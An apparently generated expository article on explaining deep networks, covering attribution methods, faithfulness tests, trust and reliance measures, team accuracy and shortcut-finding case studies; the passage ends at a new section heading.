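# Explaining deep networks to improve their performance and to build user trust, and how the two goals conflict

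## What it means to explain a deep network, and who asks for it

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, sums them, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with known answers on a large collection of examples and repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

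*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses "explanation" broadly to mean any account that helps a person understand why a network produced an output or how it works in general. Developers want explanations so they can find and fix faults and improve the network, while users want them to help decide whether to rely on an answer.

A person can trace a small decision tree's decision from question to question down to the answer, but can't do anything comparable with a deep network. The network may have millions of parameters, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) points out that nobody can predict what results when these interact with the architecture and the training procedure. A person can inspect every parameter without understanding what any of them means.

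A network's reasons matter even when it scores well on a test, because it may be relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The usual test is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count how many the network gets right. But these held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. (It was a support vector machine, an older method than deep networks, but it had the same problem.) It scored 94% on held-out posts. An explanation then showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism. On new web pages about the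 two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance. A second version, trained without many of these words, did worse on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier.

A model's accuracy can be misleading even when the data collection has no quirks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

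### The forms an explanation can take

The most common form of explanation is attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The simplest version uses a gradient. If *y* is the network's score for "bedroom" and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, then the derivative ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ measures how fast the score changes when that pixel alone changes slightly. Colouring each pixel by the size of its derivative produces a heatmap. In an example from Ras, Xie and colleagues, high values on the bed suggest that the answer is sensitive to the bed. Lipton cautions that the map describes only one image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

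*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that takes the gradient further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of an answer's score over each grid to get that grid's weight, then adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values. The result is a heatmap of perhaps 14 by 14 cells, which differs for each answer. If a cat and a dog are side by side, the map for "cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog.

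LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the network's insides at all. To explain why a network labels a photograph "electric guitar", LIME works as follows:

1. It cuts the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the network on each copy.
3. It fits a small linear model that predicts the network's score from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies close to the original.

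LIME selects the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). *f* is the network, and *L* is the sum over all copies *z* of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) is the closeness of the copy to the original. Ω(*g*) is a penalty on complexity, in practice a cap on the number of patches in the explanation. The user sees the patches with the largest positive weights. The guitar in the photograph was acoustic, but its fretboard had pushed the network towards "electric". The linear model approximates the network only near this photograph, and only for causes that patches can express. If a network labels a picture "retro" because of its sepia tint, greying out patches will not reveal that cause.

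A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would have made the network answer differently. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 laypeople sketches of explanations for several imaginary systems. For a house-price predictor, the counterfactual sketch showed two houses with different predicted prices and highlighted the features that differed. One participant, thinking about renovations, said it was the only sketch that showed them how they could raise the price. People also use attributions to decide what to do, with less justification. A participant who saw that a diabetes predictor weighted body weight above exercise planned to change her diet and skip the daily gym. But the scores described only how the predictor weighted its inputs, so she could not infer from them how her body would respond. Counterfactuals carry the same risk, since a change that flips the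 prediction may not change the real outcome.

Other methods look for internal features, which are directions or units in the network's activations (the numbers a layer produces for a given input) that correspond to something a person can name. The simplest tool for this is a probe. Researchers record a layer's activations on many sentences, label each sentence for some property, such as past tense, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the layer carries information about tense. A probe cannot show whether the network uses that information.

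Probes can find only concepts that someone has labelled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector *a* as a weighted sum of fixed directions, *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, with far more directions than the layer has units. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights *f*, which pushes nearly all of them to zero for any one input. A person then reads the passages on which a given weight is largest and names the direction after what they have in common, such as "court hearings". The name is a guess, and further tests may show it to be wrong.

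Designers can also build the explanation into the network. In a concept bottleneck network that identifies bird species, one part scores concepts such as "long beak" and a second part predicts the species from those scores alone, so a person can read the concepts as the reasons for the prediction.

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary words. Asked how many weeks there are in 91 days, a model may write that a week has seven days and that 91 divided by 7 is 13, and then answer 13. This text may describe how the model reached its answer, or it may merely fit the answer. Lipton raised this concern about an older design, in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second, trained on human players' commentary, explained them. Such explanations can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (matching what the network actually computed).

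Researchers and practitioners favour different forms of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 31% of the papers concerned concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, and 18% concerned attribution. Yet 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had used attribution. Respondents said more often that they chose a method because it was easy to implement than because rigorous research supported it.

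### What developers want and what users want

Developers want to know what is wrong with a network and how to fix it, while users want to know whether to act on a particular output. Jin and colleagues note that developers' needs are fairly uniform, but users' needs vary even within one task. For example, a house seller wants to know how to raise the price estimate, and an estate agent wants to know why it differs from her own.

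Early papers treated explanations as a way both to improve models and to build trust. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that people will not use a model they do not trust, and argued that explanations show what to repair. Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to discover that a network for telling doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. In the same paper, they asked 54 online workers to compare two networks of unequal accuracy from their heatmaps alone, on images that both had classified correctly. The workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable, by 1.27 on a scale from −2 to +2.

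Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed that the purpose of explanation changes as AI improves. When a system is much weaker than people, as those that answered questions about images were in 2016, explanations help researchers find its failures. Once it matches people and is ready for use, explanations help users judge how much to trust it. When it is much stronger than people, as in chess or Go, people can learn from its explanations to make better decisions.

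Lipton was more sceptical about trust as a motive. He argued that if trust means only confidence that a model performs well, a high enough accuracy score is enough and explanations add nothing. He suggested that trust could instead depend on which cases a model gets right. Handing control to a model that errs only where people also err should not be expected to make results worse, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs supervision, even if its average accuracy is high. He also found other motives in the literature, including the search for causes, fairness, and assurance that a model will still work when conditions change.

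The evidence partly supports the three-stage scheme. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds better than most people can. When shown mock-up explanations, 14 wanted to learn to identify birds themselves, which fits the third stage. But seven wanted help deciding when to believe the app, and some wanted to give its developers better feedback. Explanations therefore keep their earlier purposes at the third stage, because a system that can teach its users still has faults to find.

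In companies, explanations served developers first. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations and found that engineers used most explanations themselves, to debug models, and that few reached the public. This was partly because explanations tended to reveal spurious correlations, which engineers can act on but companies are less eager to show customers. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, found much the same at nine news organisations. Where explanations existed, they served staff, mostly as dashboards for editors, and no organisation explicitly used algorithmic explanation tools. One engineer recalled only one outside inquiry about the recommender in its first year, from a student.

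Other recent surveys show more interest in users. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents wanted explanations to raise trust and 52.9% wanted them for debugging. In *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded from 15 interviews that practitioners once cared mainly about maintaining their models and now give user trust equal weight. Another 50 practitioners rated their agreement at 4.18 out of 5, but the statement they rated combined several claims, so the score is weak evidence that the two concerns matter equally. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025), software developers said that they need explanation tools and that the existing ones fall short. Users may prefer other information to explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers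 checked facts with AI advice and named the source documents as the most useful information, ahead of the system's explanations, whether or not the advice was correct.

### The husky and the wolf

The best-known demonstration that one explanation can serve both purposes comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on the features that an early layer of Google's Inception network extracted from them. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

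The subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Each saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They answered again after seeing the same images with LIME's explanations. The explanation for the misclassified husky left little visible except snow.

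| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Users could correctly conclude that they should not rely on this classifier, and developers who knew that snow was the problem could collect images of wolves on grass. The evidence is thin in some respects. No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, and a second look alone may make people more suspicious. The students also knew what a spurious correlation is, unlike most users. And because they saw only a bad classifier, someone who distrusted every classifier would have scored perfectly.

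### What would have to differ

The result also depended on the explanation being faithful. The classifier relied on snow, and LIME showed this. If LIME had highlighted the ears and muzzle because people find such pictures convincing, the students would probably have trusted the classifier more, and a developer would have seen nothing to fix. Lipton warned in 2016 about explanations tuned to satisfy people. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which refines Grad-CAM, reported that its heatmaps invited more trust than the original's. It based this on the choices of 13 people with no knowledge of the field, who picked the map that best described the object in each image. The paper tested faithfulness separately, but a vote of that kind would favor a map that highlights the husky over one that correctly shows the classifier's reliance on snow. Written explanations from language models carry the same risk. In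 *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were most prone to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning.

Snow was also easy to recognise. If the classifier had relied on a faint texture spread over hundreds of pixels, a faithful explanation might have helped a specialist but not a user. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that the more faithful a visualisation is, the harder it typically is to interpret.

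LIME left the classifier unchanged, so explaining it did not reduce its accuracy. Other methods require changing the network, which can make it less accurate. Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, worked only on networks with a particular final layer, and rebuilding a standard image network to fit raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Conversely, rewarding a language model only for correct answers can make its answers more accurate and its reasons harder to check.

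## How accuracy, faithfulness and trust are measured

An accurate network can come with an unfaithful explanation, and users can trust both or neither, so researchers measure accuracy, faithfulness and trust separately. They also measure team accuracy, which is how often a person makes the right decision with the network's advice.

### Core performance

Core performance is how well a network does its own task on cases it did not see in training. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, but a network can score well on it by using a shortcut, as happened with the newsgroup posts about religion.

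Group accuracy can expose this. Researchers group the test examples by class and shortcut cue, then compute each group's accuracy. They report average group accuracy, which weights all groups equally regardless of size, or worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the group figures. In an invented set of 1,000 test photographs, nearly all the wolves stand on snow and nearly all the huskies on grass. One network classifies the photographs only by whether they contain snow, while another uses the animal itself and is right 90% of the time whatever the background.

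| | Photographs | Snow network right | Animal network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 480 | 480 | 432 |
| Wolf on grass | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Husky on grass | 480 | 480 | 432 |
| Husky on snow | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| **Held-out accuracy** | | 96% | 90% |
| **Average group accuracy** | | 50% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 90% |

A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick the snow network. Only 40 of the test photographs can reveal its flaw, and getting all of them wrong would lower its accuracy by four percentage points.

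Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a similar gap in real networks. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 images. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but only 60.0% in its worst group. Another network, which told blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, averaged 94.8% but only 41.1% in the worst combination of hair colour and gender. Training accuracy did not reveal these gaps, since it was at least 99.9% even in the worst group.

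Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set when they computed their average accuracy of 97.3%. This average is therefore close to ordinary held-out accuracy, and small groups have little effect on either figure. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the accuracy over all samples "empirical accuracy" and warn that it overstates how well a network generalises when the test set contains the same shortcut as the training set.

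Group accuracy can be measured only if someone already suspects the shortcut and has labelled the test examples for it, and Delzer and Bender note that such labels rarely exist in practice. The figures are also noisy for small groups. In the invented test set, a single photograph of a wolf on grass changes that group's accuracy by five points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by placing equal numbers of each type of bird on both backgrounds in their test set, which they could do only because they made the images themselves. A group's accuracy can also hide differences within the group. When the mix of species inside a minority group of Waterbirds changed, most of the methods compared in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. A good group score therefore rules out only the shortcuts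 that someone thought to test for, and explanations are useful to developers partly because they can reveal others.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should measure faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning) separately from plausibility (how convincing it is), because confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning the model did not use.

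Some researchers have argued that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the reasons a person would give does not help either, because when the model is wrong, a faithful explanation should show the model's bad reasons.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers whose highlights looked sensible, doubt the others and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They would not help a developer find a fault in the model.

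**Deletion tests** check an attribution against the network itself. If an explanation gives some words high scores, then deleting those words should change the network's answer, and deleting low-scoring words should not. Two common measures put numbers on this. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the network gives to its answer on the input *x*, and let *r* be the highest-scoring words:

- comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)
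- sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

Suppose that a network is 92% sure a film review is negative, and the explanation highlights "dull" and "waste". Without these two words the network is 35% sure, and with only these two words it is 88% sure. Comprehensiveness is then 0.57, which is high, and sufficiency is 0.04, which is low, and both results favour the explanation. (These numbers are invented.)

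One weakness of deletion is that the altered input, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it, may look like nothing in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change for that reason alone. Deletion also works badly when different parts of the input have the same effect. If "dull" and "waste" are each enough to make the review negative, deleting only one changes nothing, and an explanation that correctly named just one of them would fail the test. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps, and the tests built on them, assume that each part of the input contributes independently. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of input features, even for trivial models. Some methods divide the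 credit among all the features and others look for a smallest set that is enough for the prediction, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

**Remove-and-retrain**, introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), deals with the strange inputs by letting a network get used to them:

1. The researchers compute an attribution for every training and test image.
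2. In each image, they replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with a constant value.
3. They train a new network of the same design on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. They repeat this for other shares of pixels, with five training runs for each setting.

If accuracy drops sharply, the attribution method found pixels that carry information about the answer. In the 2021 experiment, three well-known attribution methods did badly on small colour images. A retrained network kept its original accuracy until 70% of the pixels they ranked highest had been removed.

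However, the retrained network is different from the one that the attribution explained. A faithful heatmap of the snow network would highlight its shortcut, the snow. With the snow removed, a new network could learn to recognise the animals instead and lose little accuracy, so the heatmap would score poorly despite being faithful. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures where the information lies in the data more than what one network used.

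Remove-and-retrain also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion with three runs each. This required 120 trainings, too many to attempt on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. The scores also depend partly on how smooth a heatmap is, although blurring a map does not make it a better account of the network. In the 2021 experiment, blurring the maps from the researchers' own method raised its score to match those of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both remove-and-retrain and a related measure called ROAD.

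**Simulatability** is how well a person can predict the network's output. In the simplest test, people see an input and its explanation and guess the output. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Sealy and colleagues (2020) described a version with a control group. Everyone studies some inputs with the network's outputs, a randomly chosen group also sees explanations, and then everyone predicts the outputs for new inputs. If the people who saw explanations predict better, they have learned something from them about how the network behaves.

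People can also do well on such a test without learning anything. If the network is right 95% of the time, someone who ignores it and gives the correct answer will match it 95% of the time, so the cases that matter most are the network's mistakes. An explanation can also reveal the output. A reader who sees "dull" highlighted will guess that the network called the review negative, whether or not the word affected the output. Conversely, a faithful explanation that consists of faint textures may not help anyone predict the output. Nor do matching outputs prove matching reasons, since the snow network and the animal network in the table above agree on 868 of the 1,000 photographs.

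Explanations in ordinary words can also be checked for contradictions. Camburu found that a model could explain one answer with the claim that an image contained a dog and another with the claim that the same image contained no dog. Such a contradiction means that either the explanations are unfaithful or the model's reasoning is flawed, but it does not show which. Consistent explanations may still be unfaithful.

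Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass every test. An explanation simplifies the network's computation, so there will always be inputs on which it doesn't match what the network does, and a determined critic can find them. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough when the network judges film reviews but not when it answers questions, or for some kinds of input and not others. They thought the same tests should apply to networks designed to be understandable.

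### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, either because there is no time to switch it on or because the operator is confident of doing the job unaided.

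Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the navigation system had failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See added two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. If a user's confidence is 70% in a poor system and 75% in an excellent one, their trust has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system or a particular moment, rather than the whole system over a long period. It is especially important for explanations of single outputs. A user who correctly believes that a network is right 80% of the time has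 calibrated trust in the network overall, but still needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

Researchers measure trust in three main ways. They ask people whether they agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably", ask them to estimate the system's accuracy, or watch what they do with its advice.

Different measures can give different results, even within one experiment. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed 107 people three rounds of 30 images from a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time in every round. Some participants only marked each output as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. Participants' estimates of the detector's accuracy fell between the first round and the third, though the effect was small. Those who corrected boxes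 were also more likely to think the system had become worse. The groups' scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly, but participants answered it only once, at the end, so it could not have detected a decline over time.

Observing whether people rely on a system's advice avoids the problem of what they mean by "trust", but simple counts of reliance are not very informative. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight used the agreement fraction (how often the user's decision matches the advice) and eight used the switch fraction (how often users change their first answer after seeing the advice). Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a system is right 66.7% of the time and people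 follow it 66.7% of the time, the final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow.

More informative measures count overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. Even these can mislead, because a user may "accept" wrong advice only by having made the same mistake independently. Most of the studies in the review therefore had people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Two further measures then become possible:

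- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the user switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Both leave out every case in which the first answer matched the advice, because reliance "cannot be inferred" there (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). Asking for a first answer also changes the situation, since people may cling to that answer and many real decisions do not include an independent first answer.

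Davis and colleagues argued that researchers should stop using trust to judge explanations. They traced the habit to the early 2000s, when the builders of recommender systems understood their programs and wanted explanations to persuade customers to accept the recommendations. Builders of deep networks, by contrast, do not understand their own systems. Davis and colleagues argued that trust should grow from experience with a system that works, and that designing an explanation to raise trust directly is a form of "metric hacking" that may hide what the system can and cannot do. They recommended measuring usefulness instead, by comparing the performance of people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine with and without explanations. In one experiment, people identified trees from photographs of single leaves. When they saw only the machine's answers, they did about as well as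 the machine, which suggests that they copied it. When they also saw explanations, they did better than the machine.

The argument is convincing about questionnaires, but usefulness cannot replace every other measure, because the imaginary system that highlights punctuation would score well on usefulness. Users also have to trust a good system enough to use it, as the paper mills show, so trust still affects results even if it is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

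### Team accuracy

A simple formula relates a network's accuracy to what its users do. Let *a* be the chance that the network is right, and let *p* and *w* be the chances that the user accepts its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Let *h* be the chance that the user finds the right answer after rejecting the advice.

When the system is right, the decision is right if the user accepts the advice (*p*), or rejects it and reaches the right answer anyway ((1 − *p*)*h*). When the system is wrong, the decision is right only if the user rejects the advice and then finds the right answer ((1 − *w*)*h*). Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives:

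team accuracy = *a*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*h*

In the invented example below, *h* is always 0.6. "Corrected" is the share of all decisions where the user changes a wrong answer to a right one, and "spoiled" is the share where the user changes a right answer to a wrong one. Team accuracy is the system's own accuracy plus the corrected share minus the spoiled share.

| | *a* | *p* | *w* | Advice accepted | Corrected | Spoiled | Team accuracy |
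|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 74% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 79.6% |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 78.0% |
| Fault-revealing explanation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 68% | 9.6% | 6.4% | 83.2% |
| Better but less trusted network | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 67% | 4.5% | 10.2% | 79.3% |

The persuasive explanation makes the team less accurate than before because users now accept nearly all the wrong advice. A researcher who measured only acceptance would still call it a success, since users accept far more advice overall. The fault-revealing explanation lowers acceptance and raises team accuracy above the 80% that the system reaches alone. Extra acceptance can also help, since with these values each additional point of *p* adds 0.32 points to team accuracy and each additional point of *w* removes 0.12. The persuasive explanation lowers team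 accuracy because it raises *w* by 40 points and *p* by only 10.

If users cannot tell right advice from wrong, *p* and *w* are equal, and team accuracy falls between the system's accuracy and their own. Someone who accepted 74% of the advice at random would be right 74.8% of the time, so the baseline users' limited ability to tell right advice from wrong adds 4.8 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the loss caused by following advice too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to distinguish the cases. The two kinds of loss need different remedies. People who cannot distinguish the cases and are less accurate than the system do best by accepting all of its advice.

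The formula simplifies by using the same *h* whether the rejected advice was right or wrong. It fails when there are only two possible answers, because users who reject advice are then right exactly when the advice was wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out that case. If a system is right 90% of the time, users who accept less than 80% of its advice will do worse than the system alone, however good their judgement. The paper also shows that two explanations could both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% while one reduced acceptance from 50% to 30% and the other increased it to 90%. An explanation may also change *h* by helping the user work out the right answer. In medicine or law, some mistakes also do far more harm than others.

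Improving a network can fail to help its users. The better but less trusted network is five points more accurate than the baseline, but its users accept only 70% of its correct advice, and their decisions are slightly worse. If they accepted 80% of its correct advice, as they did with the baseline, they would be right 82.7% of the time. If they accepted all its advice, they would be right 85% of the time.

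## How developers use explanations to find faults

A developer who suspects that a network gets its answers for the wrong reasons usually works in a loop:

1. Collect explanations for many inputs, or for the part of the network under suspicion.
2. Look for a pattern that should not be there.
3. Form a hypothesis about the fault behind it.
4. Change the data or the network, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

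The last step tests the network directly, so it shows the developer when an unfaithful explanation has suggested a fault that isn't there. It doesn't help with a fault that the explanations never show, because the developer won't know to test for it.

### Two early diagnoses

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used explanations to improve a network's design. They studied the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. To see what a unit in one layer responded to, they set every other activation in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. One of these operations, pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small region, so it can't be reversed exactly. They therefore recorded the position of each largest value and put the value back there. This produced a picture of the pattern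 that had activated the unit.

The pictures showed that the filters in the first layer responded to very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between. They also showed aliasing in the second layer, which means false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The network's first answer was then wrong on 38.4% of validation images, down from 40.5%, and its top five answers were all wrong on 16.5%, down from 18.1%.

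The comparison does not isolate these changes, because the new network also had denser connections in its middle layers. The redesign lowered the error by 2.1 points, and making three of the middle layers larger lowered it by a further 0.9 points, to 37.5%.

It is also easy to read too much into pictures of what units respond to. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) discusses a related technique that generates an image to excite a chosen unit as strongly as possible. For many units the image shows nothing recognisable, and people often present only the recognisable ones. The book also cites an experiment in which such images gave people no better insight into a network than ordinary examples from the data. Zeiler and Fergus had firmer grounds for their conclusion because they retrained the network and measured its error.

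Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault in the data. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two classifiers ranked pictures of horses above the rest almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older method.

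The researchers explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the pixels. It works backwards from the output. A unit *j* with relevance *R*ⱼ passes it down to the units *i* below in proportion to *z*ᵢⱼ, their contributions to its activation:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and the two units below it contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

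The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tag. To confirm the fault, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the deep network's answer.

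A surprising pattern is not always a fault. The same researchers explained a network that played the Atari game *Pinball* better than people do, and its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. Watching the games, they saw it nudge the table to roll the ball over a scoring switch again and again. The video game allows this, but a real pinball machine would soon have registered a tilt. Whether a developer should correct such a strategy depends on where the network will be used.

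### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

The tag was found by reading heatmaps one at a time, which is slow. It is also inconclusive, as Delzer and Bender point out, because a few sound heatmaps cannot show that a network avoids shortcuts consistently. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
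2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the *k* heatmaps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of images. Set *w*ᵢⱼ to 1 if heatmaps *i* and *j* have a link and to 0 if they do not.
4. Compute the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* contains the values *w*ᵢⱼ and *D* has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. Find the eigenvalues of *L* and put them in ascending order.
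5. Look for a sudden jump between one eigenvalue and the next. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of groups.
6. Use the matching eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group, and show the groups to a person.

The eigenvalues reveal the number of groups because every group without links to the others adds one eigenvalue of exactly zero. Suppose that there are five heatmaps, three linked to one another and two linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second shows that there are two groups. In real data a few stray links usually connect the groups, so the first eigenvalues are close to zero rather than equal to it. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of *L*, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

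For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in portrait pictures, tags in landscape pictures, and hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. It also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. This finding is better evidence that explanations can reveal faults than the usual demonstration, because nobody had planted or suspected the fault.

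A person still has to work out what the members of a group have in common and whether it matters. Delzer and Bender coloured half the zeros red in a set of handwritten digits, and SpRAy separated the zeros that a network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. If every zero had been red, SpRAy might have found only one group, which would not have revealed the shortcut. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the heatmaps in two dimensions, so that a person can look for unusual clusters.

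### Whether heatmaps depend on the network

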